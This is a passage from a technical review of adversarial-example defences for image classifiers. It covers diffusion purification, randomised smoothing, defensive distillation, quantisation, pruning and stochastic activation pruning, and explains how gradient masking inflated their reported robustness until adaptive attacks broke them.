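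The larger drop reverses Nie and colleagues' conclusion that DiffPure largely outperformed earlier defences. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 networks kept 68.23% and 69.48% accuracy under PGD with EOT, compared with 51.13% for DiffPure.

Papers on purification still often use AutoAttack, although it is unreliable for testing these defences. Pei and colleagues' purifier copies the broad, low-frequency features of the input into the image at every reverse step. With WideResNet-28-10, its accuracy was 77.35% under AutoAttack but 59.39% under PGD with EOT. The 18-point gap means that AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples. Even the lower figure may be too high, since Pei and colleagues acknowledge that accurate gradients remain hard to compute for their method and earlier ones.

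Li and colleagues also shortened the chain. With DDIM, a variant of the reverse process that adds no fresh noise, accuracy under attack was 41.21% with 100 reverse steps and 41.41% with one. The long chain had weakened the early attacks, but it added almost nothing to robustness once attackers computed the gradients correctly.

### Where the remaining robustness comes from

A diffusion model can defend against an attack even though it moves the adversarial image further from the clean one. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that the average Euclidean distance from the clean image on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and that a measure of visual similarity fell. This probably explains why BPDA did so badly against DiffPure, since the identity is a good substitute only for a purifier that changes the image very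 little.

Their findings also cast some doubt on the off-distribution hypothesis. Purification made adversarial images as a group more similar to clean images, by a standard measure of distance between sets of images. But across several purifiers and noise levels, a closer match did not consistently go with higher robustness.

Liu and Wei trace the robustness to two other sources. One is compression, which they isolated by fixing all the random draws. The purifier then maps a small ball of images around the clean one, with radius 1.00, to a ball with radius 0.24, so perturbations shrink too. Stronger compression went with higher robustness. With 10 noise steps, the purifier shrank random perturbations to 55% of their length, and accuracy was 0.1% under an attack that knew the draws. With 100 steps, perturbations shrank to 23% and accuracy was 23.7%, and with 150 steps, they shrank to 20%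 and accuracy was 35.3%. The compression acts mainly on changes that lead away from natural images, while changes from one natural image to another largely survive. Defense-GAN had the same weakness, since the attack on the principle behind it used only images from the generator.

The other source of robustness is randomness. When the draws vary, the same ball expands to a radius of 3.28, because each set of draws sends the image somewhere different. Attack directions computed for different sets of draws are almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, and averaging over draws with EOT raised this only to 0.17. Liu and Wei consider this part of the robustness to be gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the attacker did not know the draws and 23.7% when the attacker did. On ImageNet at 4/255, the figures were 63.7% and 29.5%, but these come from BPDA, and the distances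 Liu and Wei measured contradict its basic assumption, so 29.5% may still be too high.

The 48-point difference on CIFAR-10 overstates the effect of hiding the draws, because the 71.9% comes from PGD without averaging. Their own attack with averaging left 59.3% accuracy, and Li and colleagues' stronger version left about 46% in a slightly different set-up. A white-box attacker also doesn't usually know the draws, so if the defender can keep them secret, some of the difference is protection rather than masking. Unknown draws are less of an obstacle to an attacker who can submit the same image many times, because one lucky draw may be enough.

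Nguyen and colleagues' NADD, from 2026, adds more noise in both directions. It steers the purified image into a ring around the input, far enough away to escape the perturbation but close enough to keep the object recognisable. It takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 47 seconds for the most accurate earlier purifier in their comparison, and reaches 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They describe this accuracy as a record for both purification and adversarial training, but that can hold only among similar classifiers, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin transformer reached 56.12% under the same attack and budget.

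They also write that NADD does not rely on obfuscated gradients, and its chain of fewer than 38 steps is short enough to make computing full gradients practical. But they conjecture that extra noise plays an important role in "deceiving white-box attacks" that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. If the noise helps in this way, the gain could shrink under an attack with more random draws, as DiffPure's did.

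### A purifier that blocks the attacker's gradients

Dai and colleagues go further and present the loss of gradients as a benefit. Their purifier first blurs the image by replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours, a step they call adversarial anti-aliasing. A diffusion model made for super-resolution then restores the detail in 15 steps. They write that the blurring code uses "in-place operations to block gradient propagation to the attacker" and that this significantly raises accuracy under white-box attack. They recommend the step to other designers of purifiers.

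Their adaptive attack, PGD with EOT, leaves out the blocked step and computes gradients through the diffusion model alone. Under this attack, they report 80.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with WideResNet-28-10, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure.

An in-place operation is a detail of how a program stores numbers. The blur itself averages neighbouring pixels, which is a linear function with a simple derivative, so an attacker can rewrite it in a few lines that pass gradients back. The filter is followed by rounding to whole pixel values, which BPDA can handle by using the identity in the backward pass. Leaving the blur out of the gradient calculation matters because blurring cancels some perturbations and not others. If an attack raises one pixel by 8/255 and lowers the next by the same amount, their average does not change, but if it raises both, the whole change survives. An attacker who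 includes the blur will choose changes that survive instead of wasting much of the perturbation budget on changes that cancel.

Other results in the paper support this. On ImageNet at 8/255, the blur alone, in front of an undefended ResNet-50, kept 55.85% accuracy under AutoAttack. A blur followed by a convolutional network is still an undefended convolutional network, so a working white-box attack with that budget should bring its accuracy close to zero. The AutoAttack images therefore cannot have been properly optimised against the blur. Dai and colleagues also tested BPDA, which left 81.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is weak evidence of robustness, since DiffPure scored 81.56% in the same test and lost most of that accuracy under better attacks.

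They argue that adaptive attacks on their system take too much computation to be practical. This argument has the same flaw as Xie and colleagues' argument about random resizing, and it is even weaker for this purifier, because differentiating through 15 diffusion steps takes far less computation than differentiating through DiffPure's 100. The purifier's real robustness is unknown, and the reported figures are a poor guide to it.

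### Denoising with a provable guarantee

Noise followed by denoising can also give a guarantee that no attack can break. The method is randomised smoothing. Take any classifier $f$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, and let the labels vote. If $f$ gives the winning label to noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p$, and $p$ is above one half, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

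$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all the regions that contain a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses most from the move is a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the move it still contains a share of

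$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<R$. For example, $R$ is about 0.64 when $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$. The proof makes no assumption about $f$ or its gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

An ordinary classifier gets a small $R$, or none, because it labels very noisy images badly. To fix this, Hadi Salman and colleagues placed a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) and treated the pair as $f$. The denoiser only has to handle Gaussian noise, so it doesn't need to resist attacks. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, they could certify 33% of images as correctly labelled at every point within a distance of 0.5, compared with 4% without the denoiser.

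In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replaced the denoiser with an existing diffusion model. A single denoising step per noisy copy was enough, and with a stronger classifier they certified 71% at the same distance without training anything. In *DensePure*, Chaowei Xiao and colleagues ran the reverse process several times for each noisy copy and took a majority vote. They reported an average improvement of 7% over earlier methods on ImageNet.

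These distances are small by the standards of maximum-norm attacks. An ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and a Euclidean distance of 0.5 spread equally over them changes each by only a third of 1/255. The attacks on purifiers at 4/255 move an image up to twelve times as far. The vote also takes a lot of computation, because the defender can only estimate $p$ from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the certified distance is at most about $3.8\sigma$ at the usual confidence level of 99.9%. Li and colleagues consider this sampling the main obstacle to practical use.

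The proof also helps to judge Liu and Wei's claim that DiffPure's randomness only masks gradients. DiffPure adds the same kind of noise but classifies a single noisy copy. The half-space formula gives the lowest possible chance that this copy gets the right label, provided the attacker does not know the noise in advance. With DiffPure's noise of about 0.17, a 95% chance of the right label on the clean image stays at or above 85% after a change of length 0.1, so secret noise does protect against very small changes. For a change of length 1.08, typical of an 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10, the formula guarantees practically nothing. The only support for DiffPure's 46% at that budget is the failure of the attacks tried so far.

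## Defences borrowed from model compression

A diffusion purifier puts a second large network in front of the classifier and can take many seconds per image. Model compression instead makes a network smaller or reduces the computation it needs, usually so that it can run on a phone or in a car. Several teams hoped that a compressed network would also be harder to fool. Distillation trains one network to imitate another, quantisation stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, and pruning deletes the weights that contribute least.

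There was some reason to expect compression to help against adversarial examples. Distillation trains on probabilities instead of hard labels, which might keep a network from fitting its training images too closely. Quantisation rounds the values inside the network, which might erase a small perturbation before it reaches the output. It also makes the network less linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on linearity. In a linear classifier, the attacker's gain is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so pruning weights reduces it directly. However, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training needed a larger network to work well. This suggests that a robust classifier is more complicated than an ordinary one, so shrinking it could make it less robust.

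### Defensive distillation

The best-known of these defences comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It relies on a setting called the temperature, $T$, in the softmax function that turns a network's logits $Z_i$ into probabilities:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{Z_l(x)/T}} .$$

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 5, the larger probability is 0.993 at $T=1$ and 0.512 at $T=100$.

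Ordinary distillation uses a large teacher and a small student. Defensive distillation gives both the same architecture, because the aim is robustness rather than a smaller network. The defender first trains the teacher on the usual labels at a high temperature, then runs it on every training image and records its probabilities. For a badly written 7, these might be 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 1. The student learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. At test time, the defender sets the student's temperature back to 1.

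Papernot and colleagues expected this to make the student less sensitive to its input. The derivative of the probability of a target class $t$ with respect to pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_j}=\frac{F_t}{T}\left(\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_j}-\sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial Z_l}{\partial x_j}\right),$$

which shrinks as $T$ grows if the logits stay the same. They argued that the weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, though they wrote that the point needed further formal analysis. Another part of their theory was awkward for the defence. The student's loss is lowest when it matches the teacher exactly, so perfect training would produce a copy of the teacher, adversarial examples included. They acknowledged that an ideal student would match the teacher, but pointed out that real training falls short of the ideal.

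They tested the defence with their own earlier attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It ranks pixels by how much they favour the target class over the others, pushes the highest-ranked ones to an extreme value, and repeats until the label changes or it has altered 112 input values. For 100 images from each dataset, they tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels.

| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
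|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, $T=1$ | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, $T=5$ | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, $T=20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, $T=100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In the row for $T=1$, training on the teacher's probabilities gave almost no protection by itself, so nearly all of the apparent protection came from raising the temperature.

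Papernot and colleagues also reported that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$. At $T=100$, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. A reduction this large should have raised suspicion, because the network still gave different labels to cats and trucks. Its output had to change by nearly 1 between a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, so the gradient could not be tiny everywhere between them, even if it was tiny at the test images.

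### How the gradients vanished

The logits grow when the training temperature rises. The probabilities during training depend only on $Z/T$, so a network trained at $T=100$ can fit its labels as well as an ordinary one by making its logits 100 times larger. Suppose an ordinary network gives the right class a logit lead of 5 over the runner-up, whose probability is then about $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. The distilled network needs a lead of 500 to produce the same probabilities at $T=100$.

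When the defender removes the temperature, the lead of 500 remains, and the runner-up's probability becomes about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. Papernot and colleagues ran their experiments in 32-bit arithmetic. Its smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probability as zero. $F_t$ multiplies everything else in the formula for the derivative, so the gradient is exactly zero too.

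Any lead above about 103 has this effect. At $T=100$, the ordinary network's lead only has to be slightly more than 1, so even images it was unsure about end up with no usable gradient. The defence therefore amounts to multiplying a network's logits by a constant, which masks the gradients but removes no adversarial examples.

Carlini and Wagner confirmed the growth in the logits by measuring the sum of their absolute values, which averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T=100$. The teacher trains at the same temperature, so its logits presumably grow as well, which would undo much of the intended softening of the labels.

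### Rescaled logits and stronger attacks

The first attack to break the defence was a small modification of JSMA. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by $T$ before computing the gradients. They also replaced a product in the pixel ranking with a difference and searched pixels one at a time instead of in pairs. On an MNIST network distilled at $T=100$, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed more pixels. They warned that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

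The version of JSMA that uses the logits directly also fails on distilled networks, even though logits do not saturate. It fails because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. If the logit of a very unlikely class rises from −100 to −90, its probability is still practically zero, but JSMA may reject a useful pixel because of that rise. Distillation worsens this flaw by making all the logits larger in magnitude.

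Carlini and Wagner then designed the attacks now named after them, partly to test this defence. The attacks' objective compares logits directly and ignores irrelevant classes, which avoids both problems. The attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms. The table gives the average distance to an adversarial example with a randomly chosen target label.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
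|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances rose by about 80%. But the distance of 0.023 is still below the usual budget of 0.031, so the network remained easy to fool. Raising the temperature did not help. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05, although JSMA's success rate fell steeply over the same range.

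A transfer attack would have exposed the problem without any access to the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and required the wrong class to lead by a margin $\kappa$. With $\kappa=20$, nearly all the examples fooled a second ordinary network. Fooling a distilled network at the same rate took $\kappa=40$, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

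Dividing the logits by $T$ restores the gradients, but FGSM still did badly against distilled networks after this correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Rescaling also does not always overcome extreme logits. One defence in the 2020 study of adaptive attacks had its highest logit near 0 and the others near −200. Rescaling reduced its accuracy only from 24% to 18%, while an attack on the distances that the classifier uses to choose a label reduced it to below 0.5%.

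### The revised version of 2017

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that the original defence had masked its gradients and that transferred examples could defeat it. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, and the student learns the teacher's uncertainty instead of its probabilities.

To measure this, the defender runs the teacher 20 times on each training image, switching off a random selection of units each time, and computes the variance of the logits, $\sigma(x)$. The student has an extra class for outliers, and its training label splits the probability between this class and the correct one:

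$$\text{outlier: }\;\alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}},\qquad \text{correct class: }\;1-\alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}} .$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest variance in the training set, and $\alpha=0.9$. The student should then treat unfamiliar images as outliers instead of confidently mislabelling them. A further penalty in the training loss deals with very small perturbations.

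On MNIST, the student's accuracy on clean images was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and it classified fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. It recovered the correct label or flagged an outlier for a large share of FGSM-style and JSMA examples whose perturbations had a Euclidean size below 4. The Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded at some confidence settings. Transferred examples were about as effective as white-box ones, which suggests that the new version masks its gradients less than the old one.

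The evidence for this version is thin. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, used only MNIST, and ran existing attacks instead of designing one for the outlier class and the new penalty. Resistance up to a Euclidean distance of 4 would be a large improvement, since the Carlini–Wagner attack needs less than half that distance against an undefended MNIST network, and standard attacks are not enough to establish it.

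### Quantised and binarised networks

Quantisation raises the same suspicion of masked gradients, because it rounds weights and activations throughout the network to a few evenly spaced levels, as bit-depth reduction does with pixel values. A binarised network goes further and restricts the weights and activations in its hidden layers to −1 and 1.

Because rounding has no useful derivative, developers train these networks with the straight-through estimator, which works the same way as BPDA with the identity function. Anyone who can train a quantised network can therefore attack it with the same method. The substitute gradient is less reliable here than for a single input filter, because its errors can build up over many layers. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) repeats a warning that these gradients may not represent the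 true gradients.

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) attacked MNIST networks using FGSM with perturbations of up to 0.3. The largest binarised network kept 78% accuracy, while a full-precision network of the same design kept 17%. When they added a small learned scaling factor to the binarised network's hidden layers, to offset the larger activations that binarisation causes, its accuracy under attack fell to 16%. Both versions were equally coarse, so coarseness alone cannot explain the 78%. Galloway and colleagues compared the unscaled networks to defensive distillation, which masks gradients.

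Choosing the sign of each weight at random on every forward pass also greatly weakened iterative attacks. But random signs make the gradients noisy, a problem that expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses, so the weakness of these attacks is poor evidence of robustness.

Binarised networks show the same pattern on CIFAR-10. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020), they clearly outperformed full-precision networks under PGD, even with 20 random restarts. But black-box attacks, which did not use the binarised networks' gradients, were more effective than the white-box attack. The paper concludes that binarised networks have "fake robustness".

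### Defensive quantisation

When rounding does not mask the gradients, it can make a network easier to fool. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) rounded the activations of a wide ResNet to between one and five bits and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. The first two rows of the table show the effect of ordinary quantisation on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
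|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 84.9% | 42.0% |
| Ordinary, FGSM | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Defensive quantisation, clean | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Defensive quantisation, FGSM | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

At five bits, clean accuracy hardly changes but accuracy under attack falls by 9 points, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would miss the drop.

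Lin and colleagues explain it with the error amplification that Liao and colleagues had found in denoised images. Rounding activations, like rounding pixels, erases some changes and magnifies others. In the network's first layer, rounding reduced the average difference between clean and adversarial activations for perturbations up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger ones. The perturbation usually grows as it passes through the network, so rounding is more likely to magnify it in deeper layers.

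Their remedy is to stop the growth. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the constant for a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. Defensive quantisation adds the penalty

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l\big\|W_l^\top W_l-I\big\|^2$$

to the training loss, where $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the penalty reaches zero, no layer's weights can stretch a perturbation. The idea resembles the layer-wise penalty in Gu and Rigazio's Deep Contractive Network.

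Most of the gain in the table comes from this penalty, not from quantisation. With $\beta=0.001$, the penalty raised accuracy under FGSM from 39.3% to 49.1% at full precision, and rounding added at most another 2.7 points. The gain nearly disappeared under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, which left 4% accuracy with defensive quantisation and 1% without it. The method helped more when combined with adversarial training on PGD examples, where it raised accuracy under the same attack from 44% to 50%. Ten steps is a short attack, so the true figures are probably lower.

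Lin and colleagues also write that their method consistently improves robustness to transferred examples, but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this. Without adversarial training, the method lowered accuracy under transferred PGD examples at 8/255 from 64% to 50%, though it raised accuracy slightly for the adversarially trained networks.

Lin and colleagues showed that an earlier quantisation defence had masked its gradients. The defence, by Rakin and colleagues, rounded activations after passing them through a tanh function, which is nearly flat for large inputs. When Lin and colleagues reproduced it, an adversarially trained network with two-bit tanh activations had 71.03% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 61.57% under transferred examples, although the white-box attack should be stronger. A full-precision network had 50.51% under white-box PGD and 65.58% under transferred examples.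 With a two-bit activation that did not use tanh, the figures were 48.90% and 59.44%, so the flat function caused the masking and the rounding itself gave no protection.

### EMPIR: an ensemble of mixed precision

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, accepted that low-precision networks lose accuracy on clean images but believed they were more robust to adversarial examples. Their defence takes a majority vote between one full-precision network and two low-precision ones. On CIFAR-10, the low-precision networks use two-bit and four-bit weights, so the ensemble needs only about 19% more storage than a single full-precision network.

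On CIFAR-10, EMPIR's average accuracy over four attacks was 26.78%, compared with 11.58% for the full-precision network alone. Averaging lets weak attacks raise a defence's score. The largest contribution to EMPIR's average was its 48.51% accuracy under a 50-step Carlini–Wagner attack. Under PGD, its accuracy was 13.55%, compared with 10.69% for the single network. The 10.69% is suspiciously high, because the perturbation budget was 0.1, about three times the usual one, and a good attack at that budget should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero.

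The 2020 study of adaptive attacks found that EMPIR's code already handled the rounding steps as BPDA does. The study therefore examined how the attack combined the three networks. Sen and colleagues had averaged the gradients of only those networks that voted for the winning class, so the set of networks in the average could change abruptly from one step to the next. The new attack averaged the probabilities of all three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, whereas Sen and colleagues had reported 13.55% at a budget more than three times as large.

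Averaging the networks' probabilities is not the ideal objective for an attack, since fooling two networks out of three is enough to win the vote, but this simplest attack still worked. He et al. (2017) concluded that an ensemble of weak defences is not a strong defence, and this applies to low-precision networks too.

### Pruning and transfer from the full network

Pruning usually means deleting the weights with the smallest absolute values, or whole filters that contribute little, and then training the remaining network a little longer. Unlike rounding, pruning leaves the network with ordinary gradients, so gradient masking is less of a concern. Even so, published results on pruning as a defence conflict.

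Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the evidence for pruning and quantisation. Among studies of pruning without adversarial training, *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (2018) found that pruning made networks easier to fool with FGSM and JSMA, and that neither the full nor the pruned networks withstood PGD. Two later studies found that pruning helped, but neither used PGD. Both retrained their networks after pruning, which the review identifies as important for robustness.

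Results also depend on the amount of pruning. The review found that, fairly consistently, robustness falls before clean accuracy as compression increases. A study that stops at mild compression can therefore report no harm, or even a gain, while one that goes further reports a loss. The choice of comparison can also reverse the result, since a pruned network may be less robust than the large network it came from but more robust than a small network trained from scratch at the same size. Results for quantisation also conflict because masked gradients can produce an apparent gain. The review lists Rakin and colleagues' result as an improvement, although Lin and colleagues had traced it to masking.

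An attacker may have the full network but not the compressed one, since companies often compress public models. Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 without any defence, used seven attacks to make adversarial examples from the full versions, and tried these examples on versions with 10% to 50% of the filters removed.

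In most cases, pruning changed accuracy under attack by only a point or two. When pruning removed the filters with the smallest Euclidean norms, PGD examples left the full VGG19 with 7.7% accuracy and the pruned versions with between 7.3% and 8.3%. Pruning also made little difference when the examples were made on a different network, ResNet50, which left the full VGG19 with 8.6% accuracy and its pruned versions with between 8.0% and 8.5%. One pruning rule seemed to help at the 10% level, raising MobileNet's accuracy under PGD from 7.4% to 18.3%, but at 20% the accuracy fell to 4.6%. Because the gain vanished at the next level, it was more likely an accident of training than a defence.

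Vora and colleagues conclude that pruning does not undermine robustness. But their PGD budget was 0.3, nearly ten times the usual one, and accuracy on the full networks was already below the 10% that guessing would achieve, so there was almost no robustness for pruning to destroy. The results do show that adversarial examples still work after up to half the filters are removed, so a company cannot protect a public model by pruning it before release. The results are less informative about smaller budgets, and Vora and colleagues did not attack the pruned networks using those networks' own gradients.

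Ordinary quantisation does not help against transferred examples either. When Lin and colleagues attacked their quantised wide ResNets with examples made on a separate VGG-16, the networks were less accurate than the full-precision network, as they had been under the white-box attack.

### Compressing a network that is already robust

Some compression research aims, more modestly, to make a network smaller while keeping the robustness it gained from adversarial training. The results are better, but it is hard to decide which weights the network can do without. A weight that hardly affects clean accuracy may still matter under attack, so the smallest weights are not always the right ones to remove.

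HYDRA, a method that Sehwag and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore chooses the weights with the attack in mind. In the notation of adversarial training, the problem is to find a mask $m$ of zeros and ones that solves

$$\min_m\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta\odot m,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|m\|_0\le k .$$

The product $\theta\odot m$ keeps the weights where the mask is 1 and deletes the others, and $k$ is the maximum number of weights the defender can keep. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, HYDRA gave better accuracy, robustness and compression than earlier methods, but its pruned networks still did not match the full network. Sehwag and colleagues also found that some non-robust networks contained subnetworks more robust than the full network.

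Ye and colleagues pruned during adversarial training and obtained small networks that were both accurate and robust. They could not get both by adversarially training networks of the same size from scratch. But Liao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the guided denoiser) later found that a pruned network can become robust when retrained from its original starting weights. The two teams' results may differ because Ye and colleagues removed whole filters, while Liao and colleagues removed individual weights in several rounds.

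Network size limits the robustness that any of these methods can achieve. Galloway and colleagues trained their scaled binarised networks with PGD on MNIST and tested them with FGSM at a budget of 0.3. With 64 filters in the first layer, the binarised network had 67% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the full-precision one. With 256 filters, the figures were 85.6% and 85%. FGSM is a weak test, but the pattern fits the review's finding that robustness needs more capacity than clean accuracy does. A developer can reduce a robust network's precision with little loss of robustness only if the network has spare capacity.

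## Dropping activations at random or by size

A defender can keep all of a network's weights and drop some of its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Unlike pruning, which deletes the same weights for every image, this method makes a new choice for each image. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) chooses partly at random, while k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Both defences did well against white-box attacks at first because their gradients are erratic, but both failed once attackers averaged the gradients.

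### How stochastic activation pruning works

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game. In a game like rock–paper–scissors, a player who always makes the same move loses to anyone who knows it, so the best strategy is random. An ordinary network always makes the same move. They therefore let the defender draw a random version $m(\theta)$ of the network from a distribution $\pi$, while the attacker draws a perturbation $\delta$ from a distribution $\rho$:

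$$\min_\pi\max_\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi,\;\delta\sim\rho}\;L\big(m(\theta),x+\delta,y\big).$$

In theory, the best strategy in such a game is generally random, but this result doesn't show which random strategy is best. Dhillon and colleagues did not derive SAP from the game, so the argument supports randomness in general more than it supports their method.

SAP works on one layer at a time. With $h_j$ for the activations in a layer, it makes $r$ random draws, and each draw picks activation $j$ with probability $p_j$. An activation survives if at least one draw picks it, which happens with probability $q_j$:

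$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k|h_k|},\qquad q_j=1-(1-p_j)^r .$$

SAP sets the other activations to zero and divides each survivor by its own $q_j$. For a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, this gives:

| Activation | Chance per draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.870 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.760 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 3.39 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 2.91 |

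The division keeps the mean of every activation unchanged, because

$$q_j\cdot\frac{h_j}{q_j}+(1-q_j)\cdot 0=h_j .$$

The activation of 1, for example, becomes 2.91 about 34% of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. In a linear network, the final output would also be right on average. Real networks are not linear, but Dhillon and colleagues found that SAP changes their behaviour little enough to work on a trained network without retraining.

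The number of draws sets the strength of the defence. With many draws, nearly every activation is kept and the network behaves as it did before. Using fewer draws makes the outputs vary more, which makes the attacker's job harder but also lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Dhillon and colleagues mostly used SAP-100, which makes as many draws as the layer has activations, as in the example above. They applied it to a ResNet-20 and averaged the predictions over several random passes. The table shows accuracy under an iterative attack that moves each pixel by 1/255 per step.

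| Network under attack | Source of the gradients | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original network | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| SAP-100 | SAP-100, 10 draws per step | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| SAP-100 | Original network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

On adversarial examples made on SAP-100 itself, SAP-100 had 76.7% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 31.0% for the original network, and it lost 6.5 points on clean images. Examples made on the original network did far more damage, lowering SAP-100's accuracy to 50.8% (last row), so its robust accuracy at 4/255 was at most 50.8%. This difference is a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues noticed it and correctly explained that attacks on SAP are noisier and take much more computation.

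They also compared SAP with dropout, a training technique that switches off each activation with the same probability, whatever its size. Developers normally turn dropout off at test time, but Dhillon and colleagues left it on, both in networks trained with dropout and in one trained without it, and found no gain in robustness. They suspected that training with dropout makes a network give similar outputs whichever activations are missing. Adding random noise to the weights or activations didn't help either, nor did choosing weights at random by SAP's rule. They did not establish why SAP worked when the other random methods didn't.

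Combining SAP with adversarial training made little difference at small budgets. The adversarially trained network had 75.0% accuracy on clean images and 67.5% under attack at 4/255, and adding SAP-100 reduced clean accuracy to 74.1%. At 16/255 and 32/255, the combination was 7.8 and 7.9 points more accurate under attack than adversarial training alone. This is weak evidence that the two methods complement each other, because the adversarial training had used perturbations of only 2/255 on a fifth of the images, and a short attack is least reliable at large budgets.

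### The re-evaluation of SAP

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with EOT, summing the gradients from 10 random draws at every step. They also had to fix gradients that exploded on the backward pass because SAP divides by the survival probability, which is almost zero for very small activations. With both changes, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabelled the image in all ten runs, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%. Dhillon and colleagues had measured 76.7% accuracy at 4/255, which is just above the smaller budget.

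The numerical fault may also help explain why SAP did better than the other random methods, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation. When SAP's rule selects weights instead of activations, the survival probabilities do not depend on the image, so dividing by them cannot disturb the input gradient in the same way.

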